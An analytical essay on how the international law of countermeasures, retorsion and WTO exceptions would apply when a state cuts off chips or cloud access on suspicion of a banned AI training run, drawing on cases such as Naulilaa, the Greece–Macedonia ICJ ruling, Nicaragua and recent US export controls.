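Greece did get a ruling on the alleged breaches. It objected to its northern neighbour calling itself Macedonia, the name of a Greek region, and in 1995 the two countries signed an Interim Accord to manage the dispute. Greece promised not to object if the neighbour applied to join international organisations under the UN's provisional name for it, "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia". At its Bucharest summit in April 2008, NATO declined to invite the country to join until the name dispute was settled. The country sued Greece at the ICJ that November.

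Greece mainly argued that NATO had made the decision collectively and that the Accord allowed an objection in the circumstances. As a fallback, it argued that its neighbour had broken the Accord first, which would make any objection a lawful countermeasure. It accused its neighbour of negotiating over the name in bad faith, interfering in Greek affairs, tolerating hostile propaganda and using a sunburst symbol that the Accord had banned.

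On 5 December 2011 the Court held that Greece had breached the Accord by objecting, and it rejected all but one of the earlier breaches that Greece alleged. The exception was an army regiment's use of the banned symbol in 2004. That use had stopped the same year, so the Court was not persuaded that Greece had objected in 2008 in order to end it. Proving one of many alleged breaches is therefore not enough unless the state's measure was meant to stop or repair that breach.

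The consequences for Greece were light. The Court declared that Greece had broken the Accord and treated that declaration as sufficient satisfaction. It declined to order Greece not to repeat the breach, because courts presume that states will act in good faith after a judgment. Greece's neighbour was invited to join NATO only in 2018, after it had agreed to change its name to North Macedonia, and it joined in 2020.

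### Who must prove the breach

The Articles deliberately do not cover evidence, but the Commission gave the general position in its introduction to the excuses. A state that complains of a breach must normally prove it. If it shows conduct that breaks an obligation and the other state relies on an excuse, that state must prove the excuse. In a dispute over a cut-off, the suspected state would have to show only that the supplier state had promised to let the chips through and had stopped them. The supplier state would then have to prove the banned training run.

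The Commission justified the shift by observing that often only the state offering the excuse is "fully aware of the facts". That reasoning makes sense when a government says a storm forced its aircraft off course, but it fits countermeasures badly because the relevant facts are about the other state's conduct. If that state were training AI in secret, it would hold nearly all the records.

Courts can make some allowance for a state's difficulty in getting evidence. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and Britain had no direct proof that Albania knew of them. The ICJ said that a state unable to get evidence from another state's territory should be allowed "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". It still required that the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt. The court held Albania responsible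 because it found that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's coastal lookouts noticing.

No rule fixes how strong the proof must be for a countermeasure. An online guide to the law of cyber operations, also called *Countermeasures*, says the standard depends on the court, but notes that international tribunals tend to ask for "clear and convincing evidence". In practice, that means showing that the claim is substantially more likely than not to be true. The ICJ has asked for more where the accusation is graver, and in 2007 it required "fully conclusive" evidence of genocide. None of these standards has an agreed percentage. But if the supplier state's analysts put the chance of a banned run at 60 per cent, and the judges reached the same figure from the same evidence, the state would probably lose even though its suspicion was probably correct.

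Several governments have also said how much evidence a state needs before it responds to a cyber operation. Canada said in 2022 that a state need not supply evidence at the level a court would require, but should have "reasonable grounds to believe" that the target of its response was responsible. The Czech Republic said in 2024 that a state has no duty to disclose its evidence, but must be reasonable in its assessment and sufficiently certain who was behind the act. Brazil was more worried about error, and warned in 2021 that attackers can disguise where an operation came from, which raises the risk of responses against the innocent.

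The own-risk rule still applies. The Canadian statement sets out when a state may decide to act, but it doesn't say that reasonable grounds excuse a state if they prove misleading. The freedom to keep evidence secret also helps less in court than it seems to, since judges can't rely on an intercepted message they never see. A supplier state could know from a well-placed agent that the training run took place, but lose the case because it declined to expose the agent.

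### What a mistaken state owes

A countermeasure is excused only while the conditions for taking it hold. If the target state never committed a breach, those conditions were never met, and the cut-off was wrongful from the start. The supplier state then has the same duties under the Articles as any other state in breach.

A state that wrongly cut off chips or cloud access must first restore the supply as its agreement requires, and it may have to give assurances that it won't repeat the cut-off. It must also make full reparation. Delivering the delayed chips would be restitution, but it would not make up for six months without them. The Articles provide for compensation for that loss, including lost profits as far as the claimant can establish them. Interest may also be due. An apology or a formal admission can cover an injury that can't be valued in money.

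It is harder to say which indirect losses a state must compensate, and the Naulilaa award has the fullest discussion. After the Portuguese retreat, uprisings spread across southern Angola, and Portugal wanted Germany to pay for the damage. The arbitrators found no proof that Germany had instigated the uprisings. They thought it unfair to leave a victim with losses that the wrongdoer had foreseen merely because other people's acts came in between, but they excluded losses that arose only through an unforeseeable run of exceptional events. Under that test, a supplier state would probably owe compensation for an idle data centre, since a chip cut-off is meant to idle data centres, but probably not for a bank failure two years later, even if an economist traced it to the cut-off.

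The suspected state's own behaviour could reduce the reparation it is owed. Under Article 39, reparation takes account of any wilful or negligent contribution that the injured party made to its own injury. The International Law Commission was clear that this affects only the amount and form of reparation, not whether the original act was lawful. A government that refused for months to explain where its chips had gone might therefore recover less, but the cut-off would still have been a breach.

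The suspected state doesn't have to wait for a court either. A wrongful cut-off makes it the injured state, and it may take countermeasures of its own on the usual conditions, beginning with a call to comply. It might suspend tariff concessions, or stop exports of minerals that it had promised to supply. But if the banned run took place, the cut-off was lawful (assuming it met the other conditions), and a lawful countermeasure gives the target no right to retaliate. Each side would call its own measure a countermeasure and the other's a breach, and which of them was correct would depend on the same hidden fact, whether the run took place.

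But the two governments would not be taking the same risk. The supplier state is guessing whether the training took place, whereas the suspected state usually knows, unless a company ran it without telling the government. An innocent government can therefore retaliate with some confidence, at least about the facts, and a guilty one has good reason to do the same, so outsiders would learn little from how firmly each side responded. Alcaide Fernández had roughly this in mind when he warned that countermeasures can damage the legal order more than the wrong that prompted them.

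### When no court ever decides

The own-risk rule has the most effect when a body with authority rules on the facts, which requires consent that the parties may never have given. The ICJ could hear the case against Greece because the Interim Accord gave it jurisdiction over most disputes under the accord. The Naulilaa arbitration took place because Germany had lost the First World War and the Treaty of Versailles provided for claims over acts committed against Portugal while it was neutral. Portugal waited nearly fourteen years for the ruling that it had committed no breach.

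Without such a clause, the suspected state can demand compensation but can't obtain a judgment for it. The supplier state is still legally liable, but the risk that the Commission told it to bear is mostly political, such as retaliation or the loss of customers who no longer trust it to deliver. The rule is therefore weakest against governments that have accepted the jurisdiction of the fewest courts, which could easily include a powerful supplier. A supplier state that was right can't get a court to confirm it either, and its critics can go on calling the cut-off illegal.

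Mexico and the United States settled their sugar dispute in 2006 with a deal covering the rest of NAFTA's transitional period, and Mexico repealed the tax from the start of 2007. When the ICSID arbitrators ruled in January 2008, no tribunal had decided whether the United States had broken its promises, which was the only thing that could have justified the tax.

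## The view that a reasonable mistake should be excused

Mexico asked its tribunal to accept a genuine belief that the United States had broken its promises on sugar as enough. A narrower argument, which is easier to defend, is that the law should excuse a state that was wrong about the breach if a careful government with the same evidence would have made the same mistake. A government that honestly believed there was a breach but skipped obvious checks would still be responsible for its countermeasures.

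Supporters point out that states usually hide their breaches and sometimes make it look as though somebody else was responsible. Even a careful investigation can therefore reach the wrong answer, and it may finish too late. Finland said in 2020 that a state should normally take countermeasures while the wrongful act is still going on, but may be able to attribute a hostile cyber operation only afterwards. Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, had some sympathy with the concern but held that attribution must still come before countermeasures.

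William Banks, an American law professor, described the same difficulty in *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0* (2017). A state that responds early may blame the wrong government and commit a breach itself. If it waits until it is sure, the intrusion may be over and its response may look like punishment, which the law forbids. Banks's main example is the theft of emails from the Democratic National Committee. WikiLeaks published the first large batch of them in July 2016, the US government publicly blamed Russia on 7 October, and it announced sanctions on 29 December. The sanctions were retorsion, so wrongly blaming Russia would have been embarrassing but not unlawful. A government planning countermeasures would have needed the same months of work to identify the culprit.

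Supporters also worry that the own-risk rule will lead some governments to leave stopping dangerous training runs to others. A state that stops such a run protects every country, but under the rule it alone bears responsibility if it was mistaken.

### A false-flag attack on a power grid

*Scenario 21*, in the online guide to the law of cyber operations hosted by the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), works through the problem. State A wants to hurt its global competitor, State C, by tricking State B into attacking it. State A's intelligence service secretly attacks State B's electricity network and deletes system files at the national control centre. This causes local blackouts and, in some regions, stops online government services for about a week. State A has built the malware from code and tools that point to State C, and State B's intelligence agencies pick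 up information that confirms the false trail. State B publicly accuses State C and then attacks the authority that distributes State C's electricity, causing blackouts across the whole country.

State A has clearly broken the law towards State B by intervening in its affairs and violating its sovereignty. State B has done the same to State C. State B can't justify its attack as a countermeasure because State C committed no breach. State B also never called on State C to comply, gave notice or offered to negotiate.

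Mistake of fact doesn't excuse State B either. CCDCOE applies the objective standard both to State C's alleged breach and to State B's own attack. It adds that none of the excuses in the Articles depends on whether a state was at fault or in error. A few lawyers have suggested that mistake could be a separate excuse, and the guide cites a passage in one of Crawford's earlier reports to the Commission, but it notes that such suggestions often come with little explanation.

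State C can therefore claim against State B. It probably can't claim against State A for the blackout, even though State A planned it. A state is responsible for another state's breach if it knowingly assists, or directs and controls, that breach, or coerces the other state into it. State B didn't know who it was helping, and it made its own decision. According to CCDCOE, deceiving a government into attacking a third country isn't a separate breach either, at least in cyberspace. If State B had an excuse, State C would have no claim against anyone.

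This is a serious objection to the excuse. State A wanted State C to suffer a loss, and excusing State B would leave State C with that loss. Under the own-risk rule, State B has to compensate State C, so most of the loss falls on State B, which at least had a chance to detect the deception. It is harder to say whether State B could then recover the money from State A. State A foresaw and wanted the retaliation, which would count against it under the *Naulilaa* test for indirect losses. But State B would have to explain why it didn't put the accusation to State C first. A denial might not have convinced State B, but State C might have been able to show that the traces were forged.

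Someone could play the same trick with chips. A commercial rival of the suspected state might forge shipping records, or leak plans for a data centre that doesn't exist, hoping that the supplier state will cut off the suspected state.

### How the Tallinn experts divided

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, published in 2017, restates how international law applies to cyber operations. Independent experts wrote it at CCDCOE's invitation, and it has no official force, but government lawyers use it. For attribution in general, it adopts a standard of reasonableness, under which states must act as reasonable states would in the same or similar circumstances. Relevant factors include the reliability, amount, directness and specificity of the information, and the importance of the right at stake. The experts expected more confidence where the alleged breach was graver, because a graver breach permits a stronger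 response. They also accepted that a state under devastating attack can't spend as long collecting evidence as one facing a nuisance. These two considerations conflict in an emergency, and the experts left the balance to be decided case by case.

The experts disagreed about whether this standard protects a state that takes countermeasures. Michael Schmitt, who directed the project, reported in *Peacetime Cyber Responses and Wartime Cyber Operations Under International Law* (2017) that a majority accepted the own-risk rule. He gave the majority's reasoning but not the minority's. The obvious argument for the minority is that it is odd to tell governments to be reasonable and then ignore whether they were.

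The majority answers that countermeasures let a state take otherwise unlawful actions, and other states shouldn't bear the risk of its mistakes, even reasonable ones. The CCDCOE guide's entry on attribution takes the same view, even when the state applied the reasonableness standard correctly.

### Mistakes in war and the Commission's reply

The law is more forgiving of some mistakes that kill people. Schmitt explained that a state acting in self-defence need only be reasonable about who attacked it, because failing to respond to an armed attack can have severe consequences. A similar rule applies to targeting in wartime. A passage of the Manual quoted in HSE University's *Mistake of Fact in International Law* (2020) treats a strike on civilians as lawful if the attacker reasonably took them for a lawful target and had fully complied with the duty to verify it. The leniency in self-defence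 is disputed. In the *Oil Platforms* case of 2003, the ICJ required the United States to prove that Iran had attacked its ships, and it left states no discretion over whether force was necessary. Regojo Montero argued in a student thesis that a state that makes a reasonable mistake in self-defence should remain responsible but pay less. The thesis gave Iran's shooting down of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 as an example of a negligent mistake that would not qualify.

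A supplier state could rely on Schmitt's explanation. If the danger of waiting justifies leniency, a state that acted against a training run that threatened many lives would seem to deserve it too, and a mistaken cut-off does less harm than a mistaken air strike. But most breaches that prompt countermeasures concern matters such as sugar quotas and landing rights. A general excuse would cover those as well, and a government can usually find reasonable grounds for suspicion in a trade dispute.

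The Commission replied that countermeasures are no different in this respect from the other excuses in the Articles. A state that sends police into a neighbouring country because it wrongly thinks the neighbour agreed can't rely on consent, however good its reasons for thinking so. The same goes for a state that blames an irresistible storm when there was none. This is a good answer to the charge that the Commission singled out countermeasures for harsh treatment, but it justifies the rule less well, because a government can normally check whether its neighbour consented or a storm occurred, while a secret training run takes place where it can't look.

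Necessity, one of the other excuses, leaves some room for uncertainty. It requires a grave and imminent peril to an essential interest, and the act must be the only way to safeguard that interest and must not seriously damage an essential interest of another state. But it doesn't require a breach by another state, and, as Schmitt noted, a state may rely on it without knowing who is behind the danger. The Commission's Commentary also accepts some uncertainty about the future if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. A supplier state that was sure of the danger but not of who was responsible might do better to plead necessity than to claim a countermeasure. Necessity wouldn't help if there turned out to be no dangerous training run, unless a court read the Commentary generously.

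Article 27 leaves open whether a state that relies on an excuse must still compensate for material loss. A legal system could therefore excuse a reasonable mistake, clearing the state of lawbreaking, and still make it pay for the innocent side's loss. Dias noted a related suggestion that good faith might mitigate a state's responsibility, although she followed the Commission in treating breach as an objective question.

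### What a mistaken cut-off would cost

If the supplier state considers only money, it will act when the chance of a breach times the harm avoided is greater than the chance of error times the loss it would have to repay. Suppose it imposes a 30-day cutoff on a company that rents 10,000 accelerators, the specialised chips used to train AI models. Prices vary with the chip and the contract, but at an assumed 3 dollars an hour for each accelerator, the rent for those 7.2 million accelerator-hours comes to 21.6 million dollars.

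| Chance that the banned run is real | Expected loss from error | Harm avoided must be more than |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $2.2 million | $2.4 million |
| 60% | $8.6 million | $14.4 million |
| 30% | $15.1 million | $50.4 million |
| 10% | $19.4 million | $194.4 million |

Under the own-risk rule, the supplier state bears the expected loss in the middle column, and the last column shows when acting would still be worthwhile. If a reasonable mistake is excused, the innocent target bears that loss instead. A suspicion with a 10 per cent chance of being right probably wouldn't count as reasonable. At 60 per cent, an excused supplier state might act to prevent only 5 million dollars of harm, which on average would save 3 million and cost the target 8.6 million.

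Rent is probably too low a measure of the loss, because companies rent computing expecting to earn more from it than they pay. A month without it could also leave engineers idle and make the company miss its customers' deadlines, and those losses would remain even if the cloud provider refunded the rent. Cutting off chip deliveries to a whole country could cost many times as much.

The choice between the two rules also affects how carefully a government checks. Under the own-risk rule, further checking that reduced the chance of error from 40 to 20 per cent would save the supplier state 4.3 million dollars on average, so it makes sense to spend up to that amount if there is time. If reasonable mistakes are excused, the government has little financial reason to keep checking once its evidence looks reasonable.

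In these calculations, the strongest argument for the excuse is that it could protect states that are right but can't prove it. Suppose the chance of a banned training run is 60 per cent, but the supplier state could prove only half of the real cases in court. It would then lose 70 per cent of the time instead of 40, and its expected bill would rise to 15.1 million dollars. An excuse based on reasonable grounds would protect it in many of those cases. Mexico might have won on that basis if its reading of the sugar deal was reasonable.

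### When the harm is worldwide or nobody can order payment

A supplier state counts mainly the harm to itself. Suppose a suspected training run has a 20 per cent chance of being real and, if real, would do a billion dollars of damage worldwide, 5 per cent of it to the supplier state. Stopping it is worth 200 million dollars on average to the world but only 10 million to the supplier state, whose expected bill for error is 17.3 million. The supplier state would not act, and the world would be worse off. The supporters' argument about deterrence works in this case. But the excuse solves the problem by leaving the loss with the target state, which did nothing wrong if the suspicion is mistaken. It would be fairer for the countries that benefit to share the bill, which they could agree to do by treaty.

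The deterrence argument weakens when the potential harm is much larger. If the supplier state itself stood to lose 100 billion dollars, it would act under the own-risk rule on a chance of about one in 4,600, so the prospect of a 21.6 million dollar bill would hardly restrain it. A duty to have reasonable grounds would restrain it more. The law could impose that duty without excusing mistakes, by requiring compensation if the state proves wrong. Canada's 2022 statement on cyber operations is at least compatible with that combination.

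If no court can order payment, the supplier state can leave compensation out of its calculations, and the two rules give it nearly the same financial incentive. But the excuse would still take away the target's right to answer a mistaken cut-off with countermeasures. With no court to award compensation, the target's only lawful means of pressure would then be retorsion.

Someone would also have to decide whether the mistake was reasonable. Brian Egan, then the US State Department's legal adviser, said in 2016 that a state "acts as its own judge of the facts" and need not reveal its evidence before it responds. Without a court, the supplier state would judge the quality of its own intelligence, and most governments would conclude that relying on it was reasonable.

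## The view that stopping exports needs no earlier breach

The argument over reasonable mistakes only matters if the supplier state has promised to keep supplying, and on the third view it usually hasn't. International law contains no general duty to trade, so a government may stop selling chips or renting out computing because it suspects a banned training run, because it dislikes the other government, or for no stated reason. Such a cut-off is retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act, and the conditions for countermeasures don't apply to it. The supplier state doesn't have to call for compliance, give notice, or keep the measure in proportion to an injury. It doesn't have to prove the training run either, because it has no breach to excuse, and it owes nothing if its suspicion turns out to be wrong.

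This view puts the whole risk of error on the target. In the earlier example of a 30-day cut-off, the customer would lose computing worth 21.6 million dollars whether the chance of a banned run was 90 per cent or 10 per cent. Retorsion requires no grounds at all, whereas even an excuse for reasonable mistakes would require reasonable grounds.

The target also can't take countermeasures, because there is no breach to respond to. In October 2016 Russia suspended a 2013 agreement with the United States on nuclear research, and called this a countermeasure against American sanctions over Ukraine. Hofer pointed out in *The ‘Curiouser and Curiouser’ Legal Nature of Non-UN Sanctions* that the legality of the suspension depended partly on whether the sanctions were unlawful. If they were merely unfriendly, the suspension was itself a breach.

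A target can still respond with retorsion of its own if it has something to withhold. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) attributed the softer U.S. policy on chips partly to alarm at China's export controls on rare earths, metals that many electronics need. Most countries that import chips have no comparable leverage.

### Where the freedom not to trade comes from

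The International Law Commission's Commentary supports this view by giving embargoes as an example of retorsion. But it states only that retorsion "may" include them, and an embargo that breaks a treaty is not retorsion, so the example doesn't establish whether a particular cut-off counts as retorsion.

The ICJ dealt with the point more directly in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States. Part of Nicaragua's complaint was about economic pressure. The United States had ended its aid, cut Nicaragua's sugar quota by 90 per cent in 1983 and banned all trade in May 1985. The ICJ held that none of this broke the customary rule against intervening in another state's affairs. It added that a state need not continue trade relations longer than it sees fit, unless a treaty or other specific obligation requires it to.

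That exception mattered in the same judgment. The two countries had a 1956 treaty of friendship, commerce and navigation, which either could end with a year's notice. The United States gave notice on the day it announced the embargo, but stopped trading without waiting out the year. The court held that the embargo broke the treaty. It rejected the argument that the embargo was necessary to protect American security, because the treaty's security clause required a measure to be actually necessary, not just necessary in the government's opinion.

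EU lawyers relied on the general rule after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In *Third Party Countermeasures under International Law* (2022), an internal paper for member states' legal advisers, the European External Action Service (the EU's diplomatic service) concluded that most economic sanctions raise no legal question because there is "no general duty to entertain economic or financial relations with Russia". The lawyers took more care over three measures that touched on treaty commitments: import bans on fuels, limits on transit to and from Kaliningrad, and export bans on arms and on technology with military uses. The export bans are the closest of the three to a chip cut-off.

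The paper has limited weight as evidence of the law because it was an adviser's note to governments that had already imposed the sanctions. But its lawyers had good reason to look for weak points before Russia did, and they found none in the basic rule. The European External Action Service had reached the same conclusion in a first version that July.

Many developing countries regard economic pressure as unlawful coercion even when no treaty forbids it, and the UN General Assembly has adopted resolutions against it for decades. The EU paper set those resolutions aside partly because they protect developing countries and Russia isn't one. A supplier state couldn't give that reply to the many chip importers that are developing countries. It could use another argument in the paper, taken from a 2021 European Commission proposal. Under that argument, trade restrictions are unlawful coercion only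 if they pass a certain threshold and press a country to do something that international law doesn't already require.

On that test, a supplier state that cut off chips and demanded that the suspected state respect the treaty's cap would be legally safe even if its suspicion was wrong, because the suspected state already had to respect the cap. The supplier would be less safe if it demanded more than the treaty requires, such as the closure of a lawful data centre or the right to send in its own inspectors.

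### American controls on chips and remote access

The United States has acted on this freedom since 7 October 2022, when its Commerce Department announced broad controls on exports to China. According to *The United States Announces Export Controls* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips, chip design software and chipmaking equipment to China. The controls also covered many goods made abroad with American technology, and they barred Americans from helping to develop or make certain chips in China without a licence. China's imports of chipmaking equipment in November 2022 were 40 per cent lower than before.

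The United States justified the controls on grounds of its own security and foreign policy. The department argued that advanced computing could improve China's military planning, weapons design and surveillance of its citizens. Three weeks earlier, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. That aim would not justify a countermeasure, which must seek to end a breach, but it can be a reason for retorsion, which needs no legal justification.

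The United States has since tightened and then loosened its controls on chip exports. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. According to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), the Trump administration then relaxed the controls on some advanced chips, including Nvidia's H200, while imposing a 25 per cent tariff on them.

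The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, published the new licensing policy in the Federal Register in January 2026. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to at most half the volume shipped to customers in the United States, and requires the buyer to screen its own customers to prevent unauthorised remote access. Bresnick reported in June that China had not yet approved imports of the H200. Sales of the most advanced American AI chips to China remain banned.

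A ban on shipping chips doesn't stop a company from using them over the internet, and Bresnick named ByteDance and Alibaba among the Chinese companies that train models in data centres in third countries. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) described a bill, passed by the House of Representatives, that would extend export controls to remote access. On 16 November 2026 the administration acted without waiting for the Senate. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre if the exporter knows that the centre will provide significant computing to companies based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The requirement also applies if a data centre starts to serve such companies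 later. Centres that already serve them have 90 days to get a licence, and the rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media.

The threshold for significant computing is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The unit multiplies trillions of operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. For 16-bit arithmetic, the threshold is 7.5 × 10^17 operations a second, or about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At full speed, those chips would reach the hypothetical treaty's cap of 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days. At a more realistic 40 per cent of full speed, they would take about 39 days. A company could therefore stay under the American threshold and still break such a treaty. To enforce the cap through licences, a supplier state would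 need a lower threshold or a limit on how long a customer may use the chips.

The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned companies that meet reporting requirements. The bureau cited a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in those countries. It didn't have to show that any of the five governments had acted unlawfully, whereas a countermeasure would require a breach by each of them. The bureau also reserved the option of import restrictions and tougher licensing for countries that tolerate evasion.

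In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), a press release, it explained that the aim was to stop buyers from getting round existing restrictions through third countries. ("Super intelligence" is the term that an executive order now requires American agencies to use in place of "artificial intelligence".)

China objected the next day. A foreign ministry spokesperson called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction" and said it went against the two sides' common understandings (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The commerce ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and threatened "countermeasures" (Global Times, *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*, 2026). Neither statement named a treaty that the United States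 had broken. Understandings between leaders do not normally bind their states in law, and "countermeasures" in a ministry's press statement can mean any kind of retaliation. The presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule took effect. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that the dispute over chips and export controls remained unresolved.

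### The ban on export restrictions

Hofer warned that it is often hard to tell whether a sanction breaks an obligation. For chips, the most obvious obstacle is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which binds the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO). Article XI forbids members to prohibit or restrict exports to one another except through duties, taxes or other charges, and it covers restrictions imposed through licences. The United States, the EU and Japan won a case on this point in 2014, when the WTO ruled against Chinese export quotas on rare earths. China dropped the quotas the following year.

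Between WTO members, the freedom not to trade is much narrower than in customary law. The ICJ found nothing unlawful in the US cut to Nicaragua's sugar quota, for example, but a GATT panel had ruled in 1984 that the cut discriminated against Nicaragua. China, Russia and most other buyers of chips can rely on the GATT, but Iran and North Korea can't because they are outside the WTO.

The supplier state's main defence would be Article XXI, the security exception, which lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests in certain circumstances. The list includes trade in nuclear materials, traffic in arms and in goods that supply a military establishment, and action taken "in time of war or other emergency in international relations". The 1947 drafters gave nuclear materials their own exception, but not computing, so a chip cut-off would have to fit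 one of the others.

The United States has long argued that only the member concerned can judge whether the exception applies. A WTO panel rejected that position in 2019, in a dispute over Russia's restrictions on Ukrainian goods passing through its territory. It held that panels can decide objectively whether there is a war or other emergency. If there is one, the member has wide discretion, provided it acts in good faith and the measure has a plausible link to the interest it claims to protect. Russia won the case because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 clearly amounted to an emergency. The EU's lawyers used the same reasoning in 2022 to defend the EU's measures against Russia.

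A suspected training run would be harder to fit into this exception. The 2019 panel described an emergency as armed conflict, open or latent, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. In December 2022 two other panels ruled against the United States because the situations it relied on were not serious enough. One case was about tariffs on steel and aluminium, the other about a requirement to label goods from Hong Kong as made in China. If the supplier state and the suspected state were otherwise trading normally, a panel might decide that their disagreement was not an emergency. The exception for military supplies could cover chips going to an army or its contractors, but it would be hard to apply to a commercial laboratory.

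If there is an emergency, a government that acts in error has far more protection under the Article XXI exception than under the law of countermeasures. A panel asks whether the supplier state could plausibly consider the cut-off necessary, and the suspected state need not have broken the AI treaty. The emergency lies in the relations between the two states, which can be dangerously tense over a training run that never happened. A government could therefore be wrong about the run and still be within the exception. In effect, WTO members have something close to the excuse for reasonable mistakes that the International Law Commission refused to put in its Articles.

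Losing a WTO case also has lighter consequences than the own-risk rule would. A member that loses must withdraw its measure or face authorised retaliation, but it doesn't normally have to compensate anyone for past losses. A two-month cut-off would be over long before a panel reported. Whether a member could also defend the cut-off as a countermeasure under general international law is disputed.

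China has taken only the first step in this procedure. In December 2022 it requested consultations over the American chip controls, alleging breaches of the GATT and of the WTO agreements on services, investment measures and intellectual property. American officials replied that the WTO was the wrong place to discuss national security. The WTO still listed the complaint as in consultations in 2025, and there has been no sign of a ruling since. Even if China won, the ruling might have no legal effect, because the United States could appeal to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has been unable to hear appeals since December 2019. American appeals have already done this to both rulings of December 2022.

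### Computing as a service

Renting out computing is a service, so it falls under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), which has no equivalent of the GATT's ban on export restrictions. The main GATS market-access rules protect foreign companies that want to sell services in a member's territory, and they bind a member only in the sectors it has listed in its schedule of commitments. A customer abroad who loses access to the supplier state's cloud is a buyer, so it would probably find little in the agreement to rely on. China seems to take a wider view of the agreement, since its 2022 complaint also invoked the GATS.

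The GATS would matter more if a company from the suspected state ran a data centre in the supplier state and sold computing there. An order that closed only that company's business might break the rule against favouring some foreign suppliers over others, which applies even in sectors that the supplier state hasn't listed. If the supplier state has listed computing services, it may also have promised to treat foreign suppliers as well as its own. The GATS security exception is much like the GATT's, so the same questions about emergencies would arise.

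How a government stops remote access therefore affects which rules apply. If it forbids its cloud companies to serve certain customers, it restricts a service. The American rule of November 2026 is meant to restrict a service, but it works by licensing the chips that data centres need, which are goods. A cloud cut-off designed the same way would be subject to the stricter rules of the GATT.

### Treaties with one country or its investors

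Older bilateral treaties can also limit a state's freedom to stop exports, as Nicaragua's did. In 2018 the United States withdrew from the nuclear deal with Iran and reimposed sanctions. Iran is not a WTO member, but it sued at the ICJ under a 1955 friendship treaty that had stayed in force through the revolution and the hostage crisis. That October the court ordered the United States to remove any obstacles that the new sanctions created to exports of medicine, food and safety parts for civil aircraft. The United States announced the same day that it was ending the treaty, but the termination took a year to take effect. A supplier state would do well to check its old treaties before it cuts anything off, because it can often leave a treaty, but rarely within the few weeks that a suspected training run would allow.

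Investment treaties protect companies as well as governments. Most apply to investments inside the other country's territory, so they would not usually help a company that rents servers from abroad under an ordinary contract. They would help a company that had built a data centre in the supplier state and could no longer use it. Hofer noted that sanctions can conflict with investment treaties in this way, although the United States and Russia had none in force in 2014 because the one they signed in 1992 never took effect.

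Under the reasoning in *Corn Products*, the supplier state could have to compensate such a company even if the state's suspicion was correct. Some investment treaties have security exceptions that could protect the state, depending on their wording.

### Chips and data centres in third countries

China's complaint about long-arm jurisdiction raises a question of customary international law. A government can generally control what leaves its own ports, but its power to regulate dealings between foreign companies abroad is more contested. In 1982 the United States tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment made under American licences. The European Community protested that this broke international law, and Washington lifted the measures that November. The American chip rules also cover foreign-made goods and sales between foreign companies, and this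 part of them is harder to defend as pure retorsion than a ban on shipments from American soil.

Third countries also have trade rights of their own. Suppose a company from the suspected state may be training a banned model in a Malaysian data centre, and the supplier state stops shipping chips to Malaysia. If the supplier state has no duty to supply Malaysia, this is retorsion. If it has promised Malaysia access to chips, a breach by the suspected state does not excuse breaking that promise. The supplier state would have to show that Malaysia was itself in breach, for instance by ignoring a treaty duty to prevent banned runs on its territory.

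### Promises in an AI treaty

An AI treaty could remove the supplier state's freedom not to trade. Some proposals would offer countries chips or cloud access in return for accepting a cap on training runs. Once the supplier state has promised that access, it can justify a cut-off only as a countermeasure, and the own-risk rule applies. If its suspicion proves wrong, it is responsible for breaking the promise that made other countries willing to join.

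Whether a cutoff broke the treaty would depend largely on how firm the promise to supply was. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 commits its parties to "facilitate" the fullest possible exchange of equipment and materials for peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Iran has argued that Western restrictions on nuclear trade violate this commitment, while supplier governments have generally denied that it obliges them to make any particular sale. If an AI treaty used similar language, a supplier state could refuse a few shipments with little legal risk, but a complete ban on chips would be harder to defend. If the treaty promised a fixed number of accelerators each year, withholding even one delivery would be a breach unless the supplier state had an excuse.

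A treaty could also cap training without mentioning trade. The supplier state would then be as free to stop exports as it was before, subject to the WTO and its other agreements. This might suit supplier states, but importers would have accepted a limit on training and could still be cut off on suspicion alone, so some would probably refuse to join.

### Runs on the supplier state's own soil

If a company in the suspected state rents servers located in the supplier state, the training takes place on the supplier state's own territory, unlike training on exported chips. An AI treaty would probably oblige each party to prevent banned training runs on its territory, whoever the customer is. Switching off the servers would then fulfil the supplier state's own duty, so it would need no excuse and no earlier breach by anyone else.

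A supplier state that left the servers running while it waited for negotiations might itself break a duty to prevent the training run. Selling chips for a run that it knew to be banned could also put it in breach for knowingly assisting, although suspicion alone would not be enough.

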